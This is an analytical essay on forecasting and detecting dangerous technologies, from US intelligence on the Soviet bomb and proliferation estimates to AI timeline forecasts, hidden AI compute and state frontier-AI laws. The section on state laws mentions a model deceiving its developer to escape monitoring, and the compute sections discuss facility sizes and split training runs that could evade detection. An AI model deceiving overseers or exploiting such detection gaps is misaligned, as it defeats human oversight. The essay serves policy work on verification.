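The United States learned of the test because some officials had not relied on the estimate. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether anyone was watching for foreign nuclear explosions. Groves still thought the Soviets were ten years away from a bomb, as Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford (1996) recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. By the spring of 1949 the Air Force was routinely operating a partial detection network.

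On 3 September 1949, five days after the first Soviet atomic test, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive dust. The filters were radioactive when it landed. Burr (2009) notes that this was the detection network's 112th alert, and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The Air Force sent up more planes, Britain collected samples north of Scotland, and the US Navy found traces in rainwater. Several laboratories agreed that the debris came from a recent plutonium bomb. Truman announced the news on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts who were out of touch with the scientific work had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

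The network took about two years to build. If officials had trusted the estimate and started in 1951 to be ready for 1953, the network would have missed the first Soviet test and the second, in September 1951. The Soviet government had no plans to announce either test, because it wanted time to build a stockpile before the Americans reacted.

Some people doubted that the Soviets had the bomb even after the test. Truman had once thought they would "never" match the American achievement. In 1953, after leaving office, he told a reporter, "I am not convinced they have the bomb," according to Time's *EX-PRESIDENTS*. The congressional committee on atomic energy replied that a board of leading physicists had unanimously concluded otherwise.

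Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told the same committee in October 1949 that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was comparing the test with mid-1950, which his agency had called a remote possibility. The error was almost four years if measured from the most probable date. Because the estimate gave two dates without a probability for either, he could choose which one to defend.

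### The wider record on nuclear weapons

The Soviet case is famous because it was a failure. Researchers have to score many estimates to find out how often intelligence agencies are wrong.

Alex Bollfrass searched the archives for estimates by US, British and German agencies and compared them with the actual nuclear programmes. In an article for Good Authority, he reports that US and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. Estimates were better where International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had greater access, and worse for large, complex programmes.

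*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 states that probably tried to develop nuclear weapons, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons.

Nicholas Miller scored the accuracy of 199 judgments about which countries wanted nuclear weapons or would get them, usually within ten years. The judgments came from National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies, issued from 1957 to 1966. The figures in his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* show that the estimates of 1957 and 1958 contained 18 false alarms and 4 missed detections among 43 judgments. They were right 49 percent of the time, while answering "no" for every country would have been right 58 percent of the time. From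 1960 to 1966 the estimates were right 87 percent of the time, with 8 false alarms and 13 missed detections. Miller found no sign that the analysts had improved their score by becoming vaguer.

These studies measure different things. Miller's judgments were mostly about countries' intentions, and analysts in the 1950s often assumed that a country able to build a bomb would want one. Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio is about how far a programme had progressed. An agency can overestimate how many countries will start a programme and still underestimate the progress of those that do.

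The studies also count different cases. Suppose an agency assesses 100 countries, correctly finds no programme in 90 of them, and misjudges 4 of the 10 that have one. It is right about 96 percent of all the countries, but only 60 percent of those with a programme. High overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the chance of catching a hidden programme. *Misunderestimation* covers only states that probably pursued a programme, so the easy cases can't raise the score.

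Scoring forecasts literally can also reward a useless one. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* points out that this was correct, because India's first test came five years and four months later. The test came without warning, although another British report from 1969 had promised ministers six months' notice of an atmospheric test. That report had added that India could prepare a simple demonstration in secret.

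Even with these differences, Bollfrass and *Misunderestimation* disagree about estimates of progress. This may be partly because an analyst who says when a country could have a bomb will look alarmist if the country decides not to hurry. Warnings can also help prevent what they predict. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Fewer than ten did, so a scorer would count his warning as a false alarm, but fears like his had helped bring about the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

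### Overconfidence

Officials who receive an estimate also have to decide how far to trust it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman tested how well they judge uncertainty. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made up nearly all the students at four defence colleges. Each estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

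Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, while those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

Friedman scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. An official who says 90 percent about statements that are true 57 percent of the time will score, on average,

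0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354.

The same official would score 0.245 by saying 57 percent. The average in the survey was 0.280, so most officials would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. They knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

Officials also tended to favor the answer a question suggested. Friedman asked half of a group how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the two halves' average answers should have added up to 100 percent but came to 110. An official who asks one person "Will they have the weapon by 1953?" should therefore ask another "Will they still be without it in 1953?"

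Most of the survey's questions were about present facts, and officials were even more overconfident about the future. But the survey measured quick intuition, and an agency may spend months on a formal estimate. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. Brief training can also reduce overconfidence. Officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier groups' mistakes scored 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who did not, almost entirely because they became more cautious.

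### Forecasts of advanced AI in late 2026

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they used to. The 2047 date in the survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that the central estimates from prediction markets and compute-based models fell in the 2030s.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Many readers took that year as the forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later explained that 2027 was their most likely year, but their median dates were later. The most likely year can come before the median because a forecast may peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates.

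When the group later checked its predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. By then they were already forecasting earlier arrival dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

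The largest change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of this before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

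These revisions rest on better evidence than most earlier forecasts, because METR had seen Anthropic's internal data. But a true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would not have surprised METR, and the case for 2027 is much weaker if the speed-up is near the low end of that range. Anthropic also withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If several groups move their forecasts earlier because of the same figure, their agreement adds little evidence for that figure.

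Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the result fits his earlier view, though he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

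### The case that it is not coming

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas. He expects machines to keep beating people at particular tasks, as they long have. But he argues that thinking also requires judgment about goals and values, which depends on caring about the outcome and having commitments to other people. In his view, today's models lack both, and better prediction will not supply them.

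He also distrusts the people making the forecasts, because AI companies need enormous investment and defence contractors can sell more if a rival seems about to win a race. He thinks precise-looking scenarios such as *AI 2027* rest on dubious assumptions. Other doubters make arguments that don't depend on a theory of the mind. AI research has gone through long slumps before, and Sarma and colleagues list several ways it could stall again, including a technical plateau, a shortage of compute or credit, and a public backlash.

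Lindsay's point about incentives is a good reason to discount what company leaders say, but over the period Todd scored, their predictions were more accurate than those of forecasters without such incentives. Eighteen months of fast progress do not show that AI will eventually match people at everything, and Lindsay objects to exactly this kind of extrapolation. Still, progress has continued, which leaves the doubters with a weaker case than if it had stalled.

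The argument about judgment matters less to a government than it first appears, because dangerous capabilities narrower than AGI can still arrive even if Lindsay is right about AGI. He accepts that machines will surpass people in many of these capabilities, and AI may need no commitments to society to find flaws in software or speed up the design of a weapon. "Approximately zero" is also a very confident answer to a question on which experts disagree, and Friedman's officials were often wrong when they felt that sure.

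### Using an estimate

A government can act before deciding whether the forecasters or the doubters are right. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the doubters are right and the technology will not arrive in the next three years. If the forecasters are right, there is an even chance that it will. The overall chance of arrival is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. If the official raises the doubters' chance of being right to 90 percent, the chance of arrival is still 5 percent. At 5 percent, a protective measure that takes three years to put in place is worth starting if it costs less than a twentieth of the damage it would prevent.

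The median date is a poor guide to this decision because forecasts with the same median can give very different chances of an early arrival. If the median is ten years away and the hazard rate is constant, the chance of arrival within three years is 19 percent. If the forecaster is sure that the technology will arrive between eight and twelve years from now, that chance is zero. Planners therefore need to ask about early arrival directly, for example by requesting the date by which there is a 10 percent chance of arrival. They should also expect forecasters to underestimate the chance of an early arrival. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA's earliest date for the test, mid-1950, proved ten months too late, and its most probable date, mid-1953, almost four years too late.

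Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if someone writes down each forecast in a form that others can score, with a precise event, a calendar date and a probability. Miller had to leave out 54 judgments, about a fifth of the total, because words such as "could" and "might" made them impossible to mark right or wrong. Even careful forecasters can find their predictions hard to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits her January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She had decided it was wrong, then found the case less clear than she had thought.

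The technology's arrival may stay hidden, so nobody can score a forecast of it in time to be useful. Forecasters can instead predict visible progress, such as the number of qubits in the largest published machine or the length of task that a released AI model can complete. A bad record on these predictions is a reason to rely on other forecasters, although a good record doesn't prove that someone can predict the arrival.

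Revising on a fixed schedule makes it harder to keep saying the technology is five years away as the years pass. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecast every quarter and has promised to move its dates in both directions. Any forecaster can reasonably be judged on whether they do the same. A forecaster who can already tell that the next revision will bring the date forward should move it now. Sarma and colleagues warn that a yearly review would be too slow for AI, and suggest reconsidering longer forecasts immediately if AI automates more than half of AI research.

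Revising an estimate on a schedule is not enough. US intelligence reported on the Soviet bomb twice a year, but it gave the same two dates in every report from July 1948 until the test. At each revision, analysts should also work out what date they would give if their most important assumption were false. In 1947, the most important assumption was that the Soviet Union had little uranium. Without that assumption, the calcium shipments would have pointed to a large programme already under way.

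## Detecting research that is secret or spread among many groups

American planes could detect the first Soviet atomic test because the explosion scattered radioactive debris over thousands of kilometres. A new virus, a broken cipher or a more capable AI model produces no comparable signal, so an intelligence agency or regulator has to look for traces of the work behind it and judge how much to conclude if it finds none.

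### What a watcher can observe

The most useful trace is an essential input that hardly anyone else needs. For a nuclear weapon, that input is enriched uranium or plutonium. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a state can assemble the weapon in small laboratories, so inspectors concentrate on the material. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors who monitor inputs miss whatever a programme bought before monitoring began, and they can miss a production method they have stopped looking for.

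Satellite images show large sites, and electricity grid data show the biggest consumers. But the images rarely show what a building is for, and a small laboratory does not stand out in either source.

Purchases can reveal a programme before its buildings do. The calcium shipments from Germany, for example, might have revealed the Soviet bomb programme. But most of the goods also have innocent uses, and a buyer can act through other companies. Alex Bollfrass found nuclear intelligence accurate on the whole, but he reports in Good Authority that intelligence agencies judged programmes that relied on imports less accurately than others. He had expected those programmes to be easier to follow, since foreign suppliers know what they have sold.

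Scientists leave traces in journals, at conferences and in job advertisements, and their absence from these can sometimes reveal secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. Tracking scientists works best when few people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people matter for frontier AI, though the estimate runs from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. Watchers will miss newcomers with no reputation, and if AI systems take over most of the research, there will be fewer scientists to watch.

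An insider can explain what a building is for, which satellite images cannot show. Scher recommends anonymous channels for informants, asylum for their families and large rewards. The model is a US programme against financial fraud, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But secret programmes tell most of their staff very little, and insiders can lie. An Iraqi defector's invented account of mobile germ laboratories became part of the American case for war in 2003.

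The finished product is the clearest sign of such research, but also the last to appear. By the time a bomb explodes or a laboratory publishes its virus, the technology has already arrived. Some owners never show the product at all, as with the South African government's bombs and the British codebreakers' ability to read Enigma messages.

Combining several detection methods raises the chance of exposing a secret programme. If three independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a government that takes secrecy seriously will try to defeat all of them at once.

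### Programmes that outsiders found late

Iraq had signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its declared research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In about 1982, after Israel had bombed a reactor there, the government began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium atoms that can sustain an explosion. One of its methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War but had then abandoned the method as wasteful, so few analysts expected anyone to try it again.

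Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. In March 1990 British customs officers seized electrical parts at Heathrow that were suitable for nuclear detonators. But the governments did not know how large the programme was. When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors could look for them only because Iraq had lost the war. A defector described the magnets, and in June 1991 an inspection team photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

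The IAEA had been checking the material that Iraq declared, nearly all of which Iraq had accounted for. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. Bollfrass finds that inspections of open installations usually make secret work harder to hide. In Iraq, they may also have reassured people too much.

Iran began developing centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, in 1985. The public learned of its enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group held a press conference in Washington. Western intelligence services may have known earlier. Work on Iran's next plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, started around 2006. American, British and French intelligence services watched the site for some time before their governments announced its existence in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the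 IAEA about it. The plant had not enriched any uranium at that point.

Libya tried to buy a ready-made enrichment programme from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Khan sold equipment through companies in several countries, and Libya was a customer from about 1997. American and British intelligence gradually penetrated his network, and in October 2003 centrifuge parts were seized in an Italian port from the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya. Libya, which had been talking to Britain in secret since the spring, renounced the programme in December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. Intelligence about one supplier had exposed several customers. But Bollfrass points out that British and American intelligence had watched Khan when he began his career as an importer, and still underestimated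 Pakistan's progress.

With a small team and the help of a fertility clinic, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. The work needed no special material or large site. He Jiankui began recruiting couples in March 2017, and twin girls were born in October 2018. On 25 November, the journalist Antonio Regalado reported the project in MIT Technology Review after finding an entry in China's register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had already been planning to announce the births, and several foreign scientists already knew something of his plans. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, heard about the pregnancy in April and objected, but only in private.

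| Programme | Began | Public learned | Time | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | about 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | defeat in war, a defector, inspections |
| Iran, centrifuges and Natanz | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | an exiled opposition group |
| Iran, Fordow | about 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | intelligence services |
| Libya, purchases from Khan | about 1997 | 2003 | 6 years | agents in the network, a seized cargo |
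| He Jiankui, edited embryos | 2017 | 2018 | 20 months | a public register, a journalist |

In all five cases, people supplied the decisive evidence or led others to it, and routine monitoring of declared sites did not. The three governments still had no bomb when the public found out, so those discoveries came late, but before the bomb did. He Jiankui's work was discovered about a month after the births. He wanted to be famous for it, and a scientist who wanted to avoid attention could have kept quiet for much longer.

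The table cannot include programmes that nobody has found. If some have stayed hidden for twenty years, the true average delay is longer than the average for these cases.

### What silence proves

Suppose years pass without a sign. In the calculation at the start, outsiders had a fixed chance of ever noticing an arrival, but most watchers keep looking, so they have had more chances to discover an old secret than a new one. Let h be the hazard rate of arrival and d the rate at which outsiders discover the technology once it exists, so that the average detection lag is 1/d. Let u be the chance that the technology already exists but outsiders haven't discovered it.

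New arrivals raise u. They can happen only if the technology does not exist yet, so they add h(1 − u) a year. Continued silence lowers u, because silence is less likely if there is something to find. Over a short time Δ, the chance that an existing technology stays hidden is 1 − dΔ, and the chance of silence overall is 1 − udΔ. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, u becomes u(1 − dΔ)/(1 − udΔ), which is a fall of about d·u(1 − u) a year. The total change in u is therefore

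h(1 − u) − d·u(1 − u) = (1 − u)(h − d·u).

It reaches zero when u = h/d. If d is larger than h, the chance of an unseen arrival rises towards that level and stays there. The chance after t quiet years, starting from a time when the technology certainly did not exist, is

u = h(e^(−ht) − e^(−dt)) / (d·e^(−ht) − h·e^(−dt)).

With h at 0.1 and d at 0.5 a year, u is about 18 percent after five quiet years and 20 percent in the long run. The result depends heavily on how good the watch is. The arrival hazard is 0.1 throughout the next table.

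| Average detection lag | After 5 quiet years | After 10 | After 20 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (d = 2) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 years (d = 0.5) | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 years (d = 0.1) | 33% | 50% | 67% | towards 100% |
| no discovery (d = 0) | 39% | 63% | 86% | towards 100% |

With good monitoring, twenty years without a detection are no more reassuring than ten. An official who wants to be more than 80 percent sure that the technology has not arrived must therefore shorten the detection lag rather than wait. If the lag averages ten years, roughly how long the public took to learn of South Africa's bombs, each further year without a detection should make the official more worried. When the detection rate d is no greater than the arrival rate h, the technology is arriving at least as fast as outsiders can find it.

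The same monitoring also becomes less useful when the danger becomes more likely. If h rises to 0.3 while d stays at 0.5, the long-run chance of an unseen arrival triples to 60 percent.

A single discovery rate is too simple if monitoring cannot detect some kinds of programme. Suppose it finds three quarters of arrivals, with an average lag of two years, and never finds the rest. After ten years without a discovery, the chance of an unseen arrival is 38 percent, compared with 20 percent if monitoring could find every arrival with the same lag. The chance keeps rising because the lack of discoveries gradually rules out only the detectable kinds. American analysts made a related mistake about Soviet graphite in 1949, when they did not consider how likely they were to hear about it.

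d does not stay the same either. Allison and Herzog model nuclear detection as a race in which commercial technology steadily improves the tools for hiding, while the tools for detection improve in jumps after a failure. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to wider rights for inspectors, and the Khan affair led agencies to combine data on trade and shipping. The model's numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern implies that detection is weakest just before the next surprise, when officials have grown used to relying on it.

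### Many groups and many sites

When many groups could develop a technology, the chance that at least one succeeds can be large even if each group's chance is small. If twenty groups each have a 2 percent chance a year, the combined chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent a year. If a regulator watches fifteen of them perfectly, the chance that one of the other five succeeds unseen is still 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent a year, and 64 percent over ten years. To bring the yearly figure below 5 percent, the regulator has to watch at least eighteen of the twenty.

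The unseen part is smaller if the watched groups are the most capable ones, and larger if groups with something to hide avoid being watched. The calculation also assumes that the groups succeed independently. If all twenty are waiting for the same missing idea, the yearly chance that any of them succeeds is lower than 33 percent, but several are likely to succeed at about the same time once the idea is known. The two teams that made H5N1 flu spread between ferrets did so within months of each other.

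Spreading a single secret project over many sites makes it easier to detect, because discovering one site can expose the whole project. If a project has 130 sites and each has a 1 percent chance a year of being discovered, the chance that at least one is discovered in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 percent. A regulator should therefore worry more about twenty unconnected laboratories than about one organisation with twenty laboratories.

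### Finding hidden AI facilities

A frontier AI model needs a great many chips, and the chips need electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures a facility's size by the number of H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) it could replace. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants that stand out on satellite images. A facility with 1,000 uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. In one test on known data centres, an automated classifier recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all those below it, of which there were only four. The 10-megawatt limit comes from that test alone, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller facilities.

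Counting chips is an alternative to looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities housing only 15 percent. They expect further work to trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though one near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

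Developers can also train one model at several sites that exchange their results over a network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a run that needs 100,000 chips, split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think this is too little to reveal a secret site, and that a government could easily tolerate the inefficiency of splitting the run. They therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. That approach also avoids inspecting the many data centres that do no AI work.

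Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic about detecting much smaller sites. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered, draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling. That is about as much as 20 homes use, and it hardly varies between day and night. Of 796 measured commercial buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six drew power nearly as steadily, so a cluster with its own electricity meter would be easy to pick out.

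Electricity companies have already done something similar. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. At the peak, they had about 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the electricity it sent into each area with the amount its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

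A cluster inside a larger business would not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit buildings at random. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, roughly the size at which American state laws start to apply, would need about 130 such clusters running for two years. If inspectors visit a fraction f of the sites, the probability that they miss all 130 clusters is (1 − f)¹³⁰. To reduce that probability to 5 percent, they would have to visit about 2.3 percent of the sites, which is some 5,400 visits over the two years, or 2,700 a year. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

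Smaller projects are harder to catch. A run a tenth of the size needs only 13 clusters, and the number of visits rises to about 24,000 a year. If small clusters can also hide in very large businesses, the number of visits rises to roughly 6,700 a year for the full-size run and 40,000 for the smaller one. These figures hold only if an inspector who enters the right building always recognises the cluster. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, the number of visits doubles.

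Using more sites also means that more people know about them. Parshall expects each cluster to need a technician about once a year, and electricians, internet suppliers and the staff of 130 host businesses might notice an unusual installation.

Parshall and the more pessimistic researchers disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different cases. Parshall assumes a government looking for private offenders at home, with reliable data from the grid and the right to enter buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider a foreign government that hides its own facilities and controls its own grid. Detection looks manageable for a domestic regulator if the public accepts such close monitoring of electricity use. Detecting a rival state's research would require either that state's prior agreement to inspections or spying.

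Searching for chips finds large training runs more easily than it finds research on new ideas. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some ideas can only be shown to work at large scale, so a secret group would need more chips to test them. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, training an equally capable one in two years would take about 1,100, and a detection system that can only just find the larger facility would miss the smaller one.

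### Strong models inside known companies

The most advanced AI models may come from well-known companies with known data centres, as did the unreleased models that found the weaknesses in encryption. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Once a company releases a model, customers and outside researchers can find out what it does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot observe internal use in this way, so regulators cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

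Three American states have passed laws that partly address this. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which the laws define as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The table draws on *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

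| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | none | every two years | every year |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

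The most detailed public reports depend on a model's release. In California, a developer has to publish a report on a new model before making it available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the Senate passed, likewise defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish such a report, however capable the model is.

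The laws do cover internal use in another way. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that a developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois has a similar rule. The California summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn of a dangerous model without the public knowing.

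A company that starts using a new model just after sending its summary may have three months before the next one is due. Even then, officials may learn little, because SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models a developer must disclose, according to Charnock and colleagues. The company must summarise "any assessment", but it also decides what to assess and how. New York could later become stricter, because its law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

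Incident reporting also has a large gap. In Illinois, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a thief copied a dangerous model and used it quietly, the technology would have arrived somewhere else, but the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring does count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. New York at least requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI.

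The Illinois audit goes further than anything in the other two states. An independent auditor can see the unredacted documents and whatever else is reasonably necessary to check whether the company follows the law. But a company could comply fully while having a model whose abilities would alarm the public. The published report may leave out trade secrets and security details. The first audits are not due until 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects an AI better than the best human researchers in 2027.

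None of the three laws helps find a developer that has not declared itself. Companies with less revenue have fewer duties, and the laws do not cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ calculations at all. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer two years from now could use about a ninth of the computing to match the smallest model the laws cover today. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity, so these reports would not reveal a danger from a secret government project.

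Employees could fill some of the gaps. Illinois forbids companies to punish employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who trains the models may not qualify, even though they might be the first to notice a sudden jump in ability.

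Charnock and colleagues suggest that the confidential reports include internal models' scores on tests of AI research ability, the share of the company's computing these models use, and how long they work without human direction. The reports would also give the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They propose updating the test scores after each major internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. A sudden shift of computing towards internal use could show that a company is automating its research months before it releases anything. Publishing that figure might push competitors to speed up as well, so they recommend giving the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders such as METR.

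## Setting a pace of development before the danger is known

A regulator may know that a company is building a powerful new model without knowing how dangerous it will be, and often the company does not know either. The government must then allow, slow or stop the work, and if it waits for proof of harm, the harm may be permanent. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). A government with such tools would still have to decide what pace to set, and economists have begun to work out rules for making that decision.

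### What delay can buy

Suppose a technology has a benefit of 100 if it is safe and does 300 in damage if it is harmful, with a 20 percent chance that it is harmful. Going ahead now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20 on average, which is better than the 0 from stopping for good. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by 5. If the regulator learns for certain during that year whether the technology is harmful, waiting is worth 0.8 × 95, or 76, because the regulator can stop a harmful technology in time. If the regulator learns nothing and goes ahead after the year, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 300, or 16.

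The advantage of waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible. If developers could limit the damage to 10 by withdrawing the technology as soon as it did harm, going ahead would be worth 78, slightly more than waiting for a perfect answer.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish two ways of learning whether a technology is dangerous. People learn by doing when they scale the technology up and watch what happens, and they learn by waiting when the information comes only with time. A drug trial with ten thousand patients can reveal a rare side effect that a trial with a hundred would miss. But a side effect that takes ten years to develop won't appear sooner, however many people take the drug. Learning by doing exposes more people to a harm that may be permanent, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

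A technology can create danger as time passes or with each advance. A laboratory that stores a dangerous virus runs some risk of a leak every month, even if its research makes no progress. Each experiment that makes the virus spread more easily adds another risk, however long the laboratory waits between experiments. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, called the first kind state risk and the second step risk.

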